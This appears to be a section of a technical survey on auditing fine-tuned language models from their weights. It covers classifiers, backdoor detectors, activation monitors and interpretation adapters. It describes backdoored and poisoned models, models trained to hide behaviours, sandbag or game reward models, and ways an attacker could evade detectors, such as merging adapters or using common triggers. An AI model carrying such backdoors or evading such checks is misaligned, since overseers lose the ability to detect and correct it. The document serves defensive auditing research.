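A developer might add random noise to hide a task vector. An experiment in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* suggests that the noise would break the model before it hid the vector. The experiment added random noise to every matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, equal in length to that matrix's real change from post-training (overall, 12.7% of the length of the weights). Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The same treatment reduced the instruct version's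 accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%.

Noise with the same norm as the task vector lowers the cosine only to 0.71. Even for a much lighter fine-tune of 1.2%, noise of 12.7% would leave a cosine of 0.09, and over 100 million weights the coefficient would have a standard error of only about 0.001. The auditor could still measure the coefficient precisely, even though this much noise would have ruined the model.

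This evidence comes from one test on one small model, and larger models may tolerate more noise. For some formats, quantization software chooses its rounding to preserve the model's behaviour, so the resulting error can do less harm than random noise of the same length. But random noise of either kind is a poor way to hide a known checkpoint from an auditor who has the full weights and the right base.

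## Classifiers trained on many weight differences

Auditors often want to detect a certain kind of training, such as medical training or training to comply with harmful requests, rather than a particular checkpoint. Comparing a model with one library vector is a weak test, because the vectors from separate runs on the same task can have a cosine similarity as low as 0.14. An auditor with many labelled fine-tunes of the same base can instead train a classifier on their weight differences to detect what fine-tunes with the same label have in common.

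The simplest kind, a linear classifier, computes

score = ⟨w, D⟩ + b

for a weight difference D. Training chooses w and b so that the score is positive for one label and negative for the other. This resembles the single-vector test, except that w comes from many examples instead of one run, so it can give little weight to directions that vary from seed to seed.

A model has far more weights than there are fine-tunes to train the classifier on, so some w will perfectly separate the examples under almost any labelling, even a random one. Researchers therefore usually reduce each weight difference to a smaller set of features, and only results on fine-tunes left out of training count as evidence.

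A classifier can learn the training recipe instead of the task, even when some fine-tunes are held out for testing. Suppose every medical adapter in a collection was trained for 1,000 steps and every legal adapter for 200. The classifier could probably separate the two groups by training length alone, including the held-out adapters, and would then label a legal adapter as medical if its developer had trained it for longer. An auditor should check how much the training method, seed, rank and number of steps varied within each label, and whether anyone tested the classifier on fine-tunes from another source.

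### From singular values to features

Most of the features come from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of each matrix's change. The table compares two changes of the same length, one with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the other with four singular values of 1.73. In the last row, each pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values.

| Feature | Formula | 3, 1, 1, 1 | Four of 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
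| Length | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Stable rank | length² / σ₁² | 1.33 | 4 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spectral entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) | 1.24 | 1.39 |

For a LoRA adapter, these features take little computation. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, write B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

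BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ,

so BA has the same nonzero singular values as R₁R₂ᵀ, which for rank 16 is only a 16 × 16 matrix. Since the features depend only on the product BA, they don't change when a developer rewrites the two factors.

The singular values of a weight change don't depend on its direction or even its sign, so adding a task vector to a model and subtracting it produce changes with identical singular values. Some classifiers therefore include the cosines between the change's strongest singular vectors and those of a reference, such as the average of several ordinary adapters.

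### Networks that read the adapter

A neural network can also learn its own features from the adapter's weights. If it reads B and A as plain lists of numbers, it has to learn that many different pairs of factors give the same model. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, built a network called GL-net that avoids this. It multiplies B by a learned matrix Φ with about 32 rows, and A by the transpose of a similar matrix Ψ, then takes the product:

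(ΦB)(AΨᵀ) = Φ(BA)Ψᵀ.

The result is about 32 × 32 and depends only on BA. An ordinary network then makes the prediction from these small matrices.

They trained three collections of adapters. The first had 3,900 adapters for an image generator, trained to depict different celebrities. The second had 2,046 adapters for the same generator, trained on different subsets of ten image classes. The third had 2,000 adapters for the language model Qwen2-1.5B, each trained on science questions from a random subset of 19 sources. The table gives results on adapters left out of training. R² is the share of the variation the predictions account for.

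| Input to the classifier | Celebrity's attributes | Which image classes | How many image classes | Which question sources | Validation loss (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw B and A | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% | 0.113 |
| Singular values of BA | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% | 0.999 |
| All entries of BA | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% | 0.987 |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 0.998 |

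Singular values alone predicted a language model's loss almost perfectly, and they were the best input for estimating how much data an image adapter was trained on. They were much worse for identifying what the data was; that required the directions in BA.

The celebrity result is good evidence that a classifier can learn about the training data and not just the training settings. The learning rate, number of steps, prompt and starting matrices all varied at random among those adapters, so a classifier could not have used them to predict attributes such as whether the person had a beard. When trained only on rank-4 adapters, GL-net and the classifier on all entries of BA kept most of their accuracy at ranks 2 to 32 but did worse at rank 1. The classifier on singular values generalized less well to other ranks.

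The language-model result is closer to what an auditor needs, but it is poor. The best classifier correctly answered 62.5% of the yes-or-no questions about sources, while the one given raw factors got 51.6%. All the sources supply science questions to the same benchmark, so telling medical data from code may well be easier, but Putterman and colleagues didn't test that.

### Perfect separation on 38 adapters

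In spring 2026, Paul reported much stronger results for a language model in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul trained 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all of which changed the query and value matrices in its 28 layers. Most were trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. Paul reversed these preferences for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair over the other.

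| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, with different seeds |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO towards the more harmful answer |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO towards the less helpful answer |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Computed from differences in activations, without training |
| Sycophancy steering | 4 | Computed the same way, kept for a later test |
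| From an earlier pilot | 4 | DPO |

For each adapter, Paul computed the length, singular values, stable rank, entropy and similar features of every changed matrix, along with the cosines between the matrix's strongest output directions and those of the average ordinary adapter. Paul then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on about 70% of the adapters. It separated ordinary adapters from the others with no mistakes on the 11 test adapters. It also reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all six pairings of the first four groups in the table.

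Features describing direction were the most useful. On average, the classifier gave these alignment features ten times as much weight as features describing the spectrum's shape and thirty times as much as those describing length. In a pilot, the adapters trained for 600 steps had diverged the most in behaviour, but their average lengths and ranks were within 4% of those of ordinary adapters.

The perfect scores come from test sets with only two to five adapters per group. The comparison between inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness used five test adapters in total. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would put them in perfect order one time in ten. Paul also concludes that the query matrices show that a model has drifted, while the value matrices show which objective caused the drift. On the same comparison, the query features alone had an AUROC of 0.50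 (confidence interval 0 to 1) and the value features alone 0.83 (0.25 to 1). These intervals are too wide to support the conclusion.

The ordinary adapters in the comparison all came from supervised fine-tuning, while the drifted ones all came from DPO or steering. Paul made no DPO adapters with the preferences the right way round, so the classifier may have learned to recognise DPO instead of harmful training. A larger test set wouldn't fix this problem. An auditor who used the classifier on a public hub might flag many harmless models trained with DPO.

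Only the comparison between the two inverted objectives keeps the method constant, and its adapters all shared the same seed, learning rate and other settings. Within each objective, they differed mainly in the number of training steps, from 50 to 2,000. A 600-step test adapter is probably very similar to the 300-step and 1,000-step training adapters, since all three start from the same matrices and learn from the same data. The classifier may therefore have been doing something close to matching adapters from the same run. To show that it had learned the objective, Paul would need to test it on adapters trained with new seeds and different examples.

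A principal component analysis of the full weight differences has the same limitation. The direction of greatest variation, computed without labels, accounted for 20.6% of the total variation. It separated the two objectives perfectly and had no correlation with the number of steps. But each objective had only one seed and one set of examples, so the separation may reflect differences between two particular training runs rather than between the objectives.

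### Failure on another training method

Paul then took a classifier trained on DPO and ordinary adapters and applied it to the steering adapters. The AUROC was 0.00, which means the ranking was exactly backwards. The sycophancy adapters gave the same result. A monitor trained this way would have classified all of these adapters as safe.

Paul takes the result as evidence that DPO and steering move the weights in opposite directions from the average ordinary adapter. Training accumulates many small updates in many directions, whereas the steering method inserts one precomputed direction at a fixed strength, so the two kinds of adapter have very different spectra. However, according to Paul, the score of 0.00 means that every steering adapter ranked below every DPO adapter. Ordinary adapters would also rank below the DPO adapters, so the score alone shows that the classifier missed the steering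 adapters but doesn't show that they lie on the opposite side of ordinary ones.

The steering adapters also didn't work, and models that used them produced repeated tokens instead of sentences at every strength Paul tried. The classifier's failure is a clear reason for caution about applying a classifier to a method it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would do on another unfamiliar method that produces a working model. Another classifier, which had steering adapters in its training set, separated them from ordinary adapters perfectly, so their weights contain a usable signal.

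### The link to harmful behaviour

Paul tested whether the drift score predicts behaviour by giving the models 330 harmful instructions and having a safety classifier judge their answers. The inverted-harmlessness models complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary models and 15.3% for the inverted-helpfulness models. Among the inverted-harmlessness models, compliance rose with the number of training steps (rank correlation 0.986 over six levels).

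Across the 24 ordinary and inverted-preference (DPO) adapters, the rank correlation between the drift score and compliance was 0.72. This mostly reflects the difference between the two groups, because the ordinary adapters had scores near 0.001 and the DPO adapters had scores near 0.999. Scoring the ten ordinary adapters 0 and the fourteen others 1 could have produced a correlation of 0.85. The drift score therefore isn't a measure of how harmful a model is.

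Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the length of the weight difference had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. More training increased both, so an auditor who knows the objective and the training recipe might be able to estimate severity from length. The estimate would be misleading for models trained at different learning rates.

### Backdoor detectors that depend on opposite features

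Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a classifier to separate adapters with backdoors from ordinary ones. They used five features of each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, length, concentration, entropy and kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest entries are. For each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained on 400 ordinary adapters and 100 with backdoors, then tested on 50 of each. The classifier made no mistakes in testing for any of the three models.

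The ordinary adapters covered eight datasets, including mathematics, code and question answering, so the classifier had to ignore many differences between tasks. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made every adapter themselves, with the same rank, layer and kinds of trigger in training and testing, and the ordinary test adapters used four of the same eight datasets. The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 adapters, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. That rate would produce thousands of false alarms on a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each of the three base models, and the most informative feature differed among them.

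Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports a detector that uses a single number per adapter. It measures the length of the change in each of 196 matrices, adjusts for matrix size, and takes the standard deviation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this number separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00. All the adapters trained for 200 steps, so a difference in training time can't explain the separation.

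The two detectors depend on nearly opposite features, so neither feature is a general sign of a backdoor. In Lelle's adapters, length was highly informative and measures of spectral concentration were close to chance, at 0.52 to 0.64. For Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, length alone was the weakest feature, at 0.57 to 0.61, while concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83. One possible reason is that Lelle's adapters also changed the feed-forward matrices, where poisoning increased the lengths most.

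In Lelle's own replications, the training recipe could easily overwhelm the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell to 0.65, and the best of 19 features reached only 0.70. Changing the seed moved the statistic by up to 2.4 times as much as varying the amount of poison across its whole range. Adding more clean adapters wouldn't solve this, because the scores of the existing ones already overlapped with those of most poisoned adapters. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with clean runs on the same base model with several seeds.

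The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, poisoned and clean adapters still separated perfectly at ranks 8 and 32, but the threshold from rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files and set a separate threshold for each rank.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the same statistic dropped to 0.56, while the average length scored 1.00. That comparison used only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few adapters, a feature with no signal would separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle had many features to choose from.

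### Drift compared with a matched benign model

An auditor who knows how a suspect model was fine-tuned can control for the training recipe. *SilentCall* compares poisoned fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with benign ones trained on the same data without the poisoned half. For each weight matrix, it measures drift from the base model with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40.0% of the base's weights lie below some value and 40.7% of the suspect's do, the gap there is 0.007. The statistic ignores the positions of the weights, so it measures how much the distribution of their values changed but contains no information about the task vector's direction.

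The largest drift in any matrix was 2.20 times as great for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model as for the benign one, and 1.46 times as great for the larger model. The poisoned models had also trained for about twice as many steps. At equal numbers of steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25, so longer training explains only part of the gap. The larger model would then fall below the suggested alarm threshold of 1.3.

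There was only one benign run for each model size, so the normal variation between seeds is unknown. In Lelle's experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, clean adapters that differed only in seed varied by up to 9% on a different statistic. If the variation here were similar, a gap of 25% would still stand out, but an auditor would need several benign runs to measure it. This experiment also lacks a model trained on the clean data plus an equal amount of harmless new material. Learning any additional task, malicious or not, might move the weights further. The comparison would also be undermined if a developer misreported the recipe, and nobody has measured how large a mismatch would invalidate it.

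### Graph networks for models without a known base

Most of these methods need an adapter or a weight difference, but *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) classifies a model from its complete weights. It turns the model into a graph, with a node for each hidden unit and an edge for each weight, and applies the same update rule at every node. Reordering the hidden units leaves the graph unchanged, so the classifier gives the same answer. In one version, the attention edges hold entries of the products of paired matrices, so rewriting a pair without changing its product also leaves the graph unchanged.

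One test used models with 90,000 to 150,000 parameters, trained from scratch on different mixtures of Shakespeare, short stories and Wikipedia. The classifier estimated each corpus's share with an average error of 12 percentage points. An earlier graph design had an error of 14 points, and networks that took the weights as a flat list had errors of about 20. Removing the layers that represent individual tokens made the predictions worse, so those layers contain some of the evidence about the training mixture.

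To test fine-tuning detection, they trained 4,000 models with 3 to 5 million parameters on Shakespeare, then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia with LoRA. The best version of the method identified the fine-tuned models with 86% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.956. Another version classified individual weights as changed or unchanged with 95% accuracy. An auditor who has the base model could answer both questions exactly by subtracting its weights, so the method would be most useful when the base model is missing.

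All the fine-tuned models were trained further with LoRA on the same Wikipedia corpus. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise the effects of LoRA, of Wikipedia text or of any further training, and the experiment doesn't show which. The models are also more than a thousand times smaller than a typical seven-billion-parameter language model, and Wolanowsky and colleagues expect that much larger models will need different graph methods.

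### Testing on other people's fine-tunes

In all six studies, the researchers made their own test models, usually with the same software and settings as the training models. A random split of such models measures how well a classifier recognises more models from the same source. An auditor can make a harder test from the same data by holding out all the models that share a seed, rank, training method or contributor, one group at a time. Putterman and colleagues' networks mostly passed a test of this kind on new ranks, but Paul's classifier failed one on steering adapters.

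The labels in the training collection also need to be independent of the training recipe. For Paul's question, that would mean including ordinary and harmful adapters from both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, each with several seeds. As a check, the auditor could train the same classifier to predict the method or number of steps from the features. If it does so easily, those properties need to be balanced across the labels.

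Merged models are also a problem for classifiers that use spectral features. Suppose a developer adds T adapters with the same singular values that act along perpendicular input and output directions. Each singular value then appears T times in the merge, so the concentration falls by a factor of T and the entropy rises by ln T. Merging a backdoored adapter with seven ordinary ones could therefore hide its high concentration. A linear classifier on the full weight difference is easier to interpret here because its score for a plain merge, apart from the constant b, is the sum of the adapters' scores, each multiplied by its merge coefficient. Paul didn't train any adapters on a mixture of objectives, so it isn't known whether their signatures would add in the same way.

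## Reading a weight difference that matches nothing in the library

Library searches and trained classifiers can only recognise the kinds of training that somebody included in them. If an auditor fits the library's entries to a weight difference and nearly all of it remains in the residual, the model may have learned something that no entry covers. The auditor can still find which inputs the difference acts on most strongly, or try to get a description of the behaviour it produces.

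Before doing so, the auditor has to choose between the residual and the whole difference. When a merge contains a known checkpoint, subtracting that checkpoint at its fitted coefficient keeps it from masking the other ingredients. Subtracting a match that is a separate run on the same task does more harm than good. If the two runs have a cosine of 0.2, subtracting the library vector at its projection coefficient removes only a fifth of what they share and adds details specific to the library's run. Researchers have tested the methods in this section on whole weight differences, and the whole difference is also the sensible choice when nothing in the library matches.

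### Monitoring the strongest directions of change

A singular value decomposition writes the change in a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction vᵢ and adds to the output along one direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes that the strongest pieces correspond to the behaviours a model acquired in fine-tuning. Its method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix. A 32-layer model therefore gives 1,280 directions.

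The auditor then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. If the similarity at any token (a word or word fragment) in a later conversation falls outside the range for any direction, WeightWatch flags the conversation and widens that range. This requires no examples of bad inputs and no knowledge of what the directions mean.

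The false-positive rate falls as the number of ordinary conversations grows. The nth conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the chance of a false positive is at most about 2t/n. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% with 1,280 directions would take 256,000 conversations. The true rate is lower when one unusual conversation sets new extremes along several directions at once.

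Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| Training that installed the backdoor | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two types of trigger | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
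| Full fine-tuning, multiple triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which excludes the result in the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, and report a much better result with other words. The lower figure still matters because an attacker could deliberately choose common words.

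They also tested three models trained to forget or block a subject, where the inputs to flag were questions about that subject. WeightWatch flagged 91.0% of these conversations for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and 95.4% for one trained to block harmful content, but only 36.2% for a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The false-positive rates, in the same order, were 1.79%, 0.90% and 0.74%.

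The directions contain information that the size of the change doesn't. WeightWatch detected at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on each of five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning. A baseline that measured only how far fine-tuning had moved the activations detected between 11.5% and 97.4%. Subtracting the base model's weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

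### From a direction to a topic

An alarm flags one conversation but doesn't show what the model learned. To interpret the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise in at most ten words what these had in common.

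Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 new prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that Qwen uses emoji most, but the number of directions is a poor measure of how often a model uses them, since OLMo used them about four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. Testing each model's own base on the same prompts would show whether fine-tuning introduced the habit.

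OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could also check the summaries against it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only 0.10–0.13% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, yet three directions reflected them. No direction reflected political content, which made up 1.7–3.7%. The researchers suggest that some of the data had little effect on behaviour. If no direction reflects a topic, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the training data didn't contain it.

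The search can only find behaviours that occur somewhere in the conversations, so if a backdoor's trigger never appears among the million, the search won't link any direction to it. For monitoring, the trigger must instead be rare in the ordinary conversations, because a common trigger widens the normal range and hides later uses.

### Keeping one direction per matrix

An auditor can also simplify the model by keeping only the part of each matrix's change along its strongest direction, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The auditor adds these parts to the base model and questions the resulting model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduced this method, called rank-one truncation, in 2026.

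The test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and loyalty to a foreign government. Each model learned its behaviour from either synthetic documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it. Further training, with either supervised fine-tuning or KTO (a preference-training method similar to DPO), taught the model not to confess.

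Truncation could help if learning the behaviour and learning to conceal it changed each matrix in different directions. Suppose the change for the behaviour has strength 3, the change for concealment has strength 1, and the two are perpendicular on both the input and output sides. Truncating to the strongest direction then keeps the behaviour and removes the concealment. With the strengths reversed, it would do the opposite. If the two changes overlap, the strongest direction is a mixture of both.

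Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on the 28 models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on the 28 trained on transcripts. This may be due to the use of questions to test the models as much as to the geometry of their weight differences. A model trained on descriptions of its behaviour has learned words for it, while one trained on demonstrations may only have learned to act that way, in which case removing the concealment wouldn't enable it to describe the behaviour.

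One direction may also be too few for other models. The strongest piece's share of a matrix change's squared length is 1 divided by the stable rank, or 67% at a stable rank of 1.5. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, the average given earlier for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct gives a stable rank of about 154, so truncation would discard more than 99% of the squared length. The discarded part can matter, since in one of Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoored models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

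The same work also introduced adversarial decoding, which doesn't need the weights. It compares the fine-tuned model's word probabilities with a reference model's, and amplifies the differences to bring out words that fine-tuning suppressed. This method performed as well as truncation. When no base model is available, the reference can be a model with a safety prompt.

### Training an adapter to describe the change

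Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get the description from the model itself. Their method, *diff interpretation tuning*, starts with many fine-tunes of one base, each with a known description. It trains a single LoRA adapter A to minimise the average error over all of them:

loss(A) = average over i of error(Mᵢ + A, question, descriptionᵢ).

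Mᵢ is the ith fine-tuned model, whose weights stay fixed. If the training generalises, adding A to a new fine-tune of the same base makes that model answer questions about what it learned.

In their main experiment, each fine-tune referred to a secret topic, such as basketball, only when a prompt began with a particular three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on 100 others with new topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the code. It also worked on LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank than those it was trained on. On full fine-tunes, it did well for Gemma 3 4B but less well for Qwen3-4B.

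Goel and colleagues trained a separate adapter to summarise new knowledge. Each model used with this adapter had been trained on 100 invented news stories that shared an underlying headline, which never appeared in the stories. They then tested each adapter on the other adapter's models.

| Adapter | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma 3 4B | Headlines, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
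| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless outside its own setting. This is a serious problem for an auditor whose library has no match, because the auditor doesn't know which setting the suspect belongs to. The method also failed to recover triggers. An adapter trained to report the three-digit code got none of 100 right on each of five base models. Goel and colleagues compare this to reading a program that prints "yes" for one secret password. The reader can see that the program can print "yes" but can't work out the password.

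### Broader training and invented behaviours

Training on a wider range of fine-tunes helped. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.3-70B on about 600 fine-tunes in six categories, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful roleplay. They then used DPO to teach it to prefer accurate reports to plausible but invented ones. On AuditBench, an AI agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With the adapter, it succeeded on 59% of attempts, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

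Adapters of this kind also produce false reports of behaviours, especially behaviours in their training sets. Two models from an earlier auditing game deliberately underperformed on tests, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues tested these two with a second adapter, whose training set included models that deliberately underperform. Its answers described some form of deliberate underperformance 33.0% of the time for these two models, only about twice the 15.8% rate for AuditBench models that didn't underperform.

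Even correct descriptions can miss the main point. One model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The six-category adapter identified 16 of these habits but never the goal behind them.

With Qwen3-14B, the share of correct answers on AuditBench rose from 1.9% with one training category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. *WaXup* found that adapters trained by the original method also memorised their 520 training models within about 300 steps. Its remedy is to train on weighted averages of pairs of fine-tunes, with descriptions that combine both behaviours. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. Averaging can't supply behaviours that none of the original models has, and transfer from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning remains difficult.

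The gains from merging were largest on the transcript-trained models, where rank-one truncation did poorly. They were smallest, at 0.36 points, on models trained with synthetic documents and then KTO. An auditor therefore has reason to try both merging and truncation.

It isn't clear whether these adapters read the weight change. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter reads the weights or the activations those weights produce. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector at a single layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct reports. This suggests that the model could already report much of its behaviour and that the vector only made it more likely to do so.

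### Ranking tokens by how strongly the difference acts on them

Khilar's method looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect. A model that has learned to watch for a phrase should have changed the matrices that read the phrase's tokens. For each token k and layer l, the method computes

s(k) = average of |ΔW·x(k)| over the layer's attention or feed-forward input matrices.

Here x(k) is the token's activation at the input to that layer of the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. ΔW is the difference in weights between the suspect model and an ordinary fine-tune.

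These raw scores mostly reflect the base model, so Khilar standardises them using differences between pairs of ordinary fine-tunes. If a token scores 5.0 where ordinary pairs average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standardised score is only 0.4. If a token scores 2.0 where they average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its standardised score is 10. The method takes each token's highest standardised score over the early layers, then returns the top-scoring token that consists only of letters and has at least three.

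Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test triggers. The procedure returned part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. On three earlier triggers, the standardised scores found all three and the raw scores found none.

This result is far above the adapter's 0 out of 100, but it comes from a different task. The adapter had to report a number, and Khilar's rule for choosing the answer excludes digits.

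The same scores can also be used to flag a model whose top score is higher than that of every ordinary fine-tune held out to set the threshold. At first, this method falsely flagged two of six ordinary models because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling all the weight changes to a typical length removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test.

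The experiments used one synthetic task and models with at most half a billion parameters, and an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The changes the statistic detects may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor had stopped working.

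### Giving the weights to a language model

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could read the raw weights of small neural networks and tell what the networks did. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of this work at the Alan Turing Institute and extended it to language models. They gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter models as plain text. One model was poisoned, so it produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. They told Astra that one of the two was poisoned and asked which. Astra could read and write files but couldn't run code.

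| Comparison | Correct answers by Astra |
|---|---|
| Clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Clean model and the same model after poisoned fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless adapter and malicious adapter | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter and backdoored adapter, less reasoning | 13 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter and backdoored adapter, more reasoning | 17 of 32 |

Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the result for poisoned fine-tuning is weak evidence of any ability. This result matters most here because the poisoned model differed from the clean one only by fine-tuning. The model poisoned throughout was trained separately from the start, so its weights differed much more from the clean model's.

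A score of at least 23 out of 32 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the trials were independent. But the trials reused the same two malicious and two harmless adapters, so Astra may have picked up on some quirk of those four.

Astra never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. In the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed trained embeddings for some rarely used tokens that looked untouched in the clean model. It took those tokens to be the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that training had made the model stop early. Astra knew that one model in every pair was suspicious, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for clean models.

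The ban on running code made the task much harder than a real audit. An auditor who has both the clean model and its fine-tuned version can compute the exact weight difference with a few lines of code. A language model with tools could then apply the other methods in this section, which seems more promising than having it read numbers as text.

### Choosing a method and checking its answer

The methods differ in what an auditor must have and in how specific a result they give.

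| Method | Reference models | Text the auditor supplies | Runs the suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Base | Many ordinary conversations | Yes | Alarm on an input, or a direction with typical conversations |
| Rank-one truncation | Base | Questions about behaviour | Only in simplified form | Answers that may reveal the behaviour |
| Trained adapter | Base and hundreds or thousands of labelled fine-tunes | Questions about behaviour | Yes, with the adapter added | Description in words |
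| Token ranking | Base and about six ordinary fine-tunes | Five sentence openings, for the base only | No | One candidate trigger token |
| Language model reading weights | A clean model for comparison | None | No | Choice between two models, with reasons |

Only the trained adapter needs labelled examples of the kinds of behaviour an auditor is looking for. Collecting them takes a lot of work, but the adapter then works on any compatible fine-tune of the same base. Token ranking suits a suspect model that the auditor doesn't want to run yet. If the concern is unusual behaviour rather than a backdoor, a token is unlikely to help much, and WeightWatch's typical conversations or an adapter's description would be better starting points.

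The auditor can check each kind of result with a different behavioural test. When WeightWatch flags a conversation, the auditor can remove phrases from it one at a time and see which removal returns the suspect's answer to normal. To test a direction, the auditor can write new prompts on its apparent topic and compare the suspect's answers with the base's, as in the emoji test but with the right control.

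If a rank-one truncation of the weight difference reveals a behaviour, the auditor should test the full model for it, because the truncated model may have behaviours that the rest of the weight change suppresses. The auditor should write prompts that would elicit the behaviour rather than ask the model about it, since the model may have been trained not to disclose it.

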